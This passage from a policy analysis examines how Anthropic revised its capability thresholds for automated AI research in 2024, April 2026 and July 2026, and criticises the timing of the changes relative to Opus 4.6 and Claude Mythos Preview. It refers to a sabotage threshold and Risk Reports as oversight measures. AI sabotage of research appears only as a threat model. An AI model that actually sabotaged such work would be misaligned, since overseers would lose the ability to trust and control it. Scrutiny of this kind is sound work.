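| A reason that could be wrong? | Yes | Yes for the policy as a whole, but less clearly for this test |

The 2024 change looks like a correction. An Anthropic staff member described the company's models at the time as far from the thresholds, so the change gave the company little immediate freedom. Anthropic also gave a specific reason: replication at the level it first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The lack of a second score matters less when no model was near either threshold. The practical effect was probably small, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because of biological and chemical weapons risks.

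The timing of the 2026 change is harder to defend. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below the entry-level threshold, and its February risk report then covered the same model's risks from automated research under the new policy, so readers have something close to an assessment of one model under both versions. But the old test would have mattered most for Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that followed within about two months. Publishing Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview under both versions would have shown whether the new threshold changed the outcome.

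Anthropic also explained some of the changes better than others. It explained at length why it no longer wanted to make strict promises that competitors might not match. That explains why it changed the consequences of crossing a threshold, but not why the entry-level researcher was the wrong measure. In the April changelog, Anthropic called that month's changes "mostly clarificatory". It acknowledged some substantive changes to the automated research threshold, but said only that they better reflected its underlying intent. The best justification is that the separate sabotage threshold describes the danger more directly, and that regular Risk Reports must now address that danger whether or not a model can do a junior researcher's job. The revision therefore corrected a poor proxy for sabotage but also weakened the company's commitments on automated research.

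The July 2026 revision gave a much clearer reason. Anthropic described the exact case it wanted to exclude and why, so anyone who disagrees knows what to argue against. But the timing of the revision was worse, because the new definition took effect on 8 July and METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed even this stricter line by 15 July. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by applying both the April definition and the new one in a single Risk Report.
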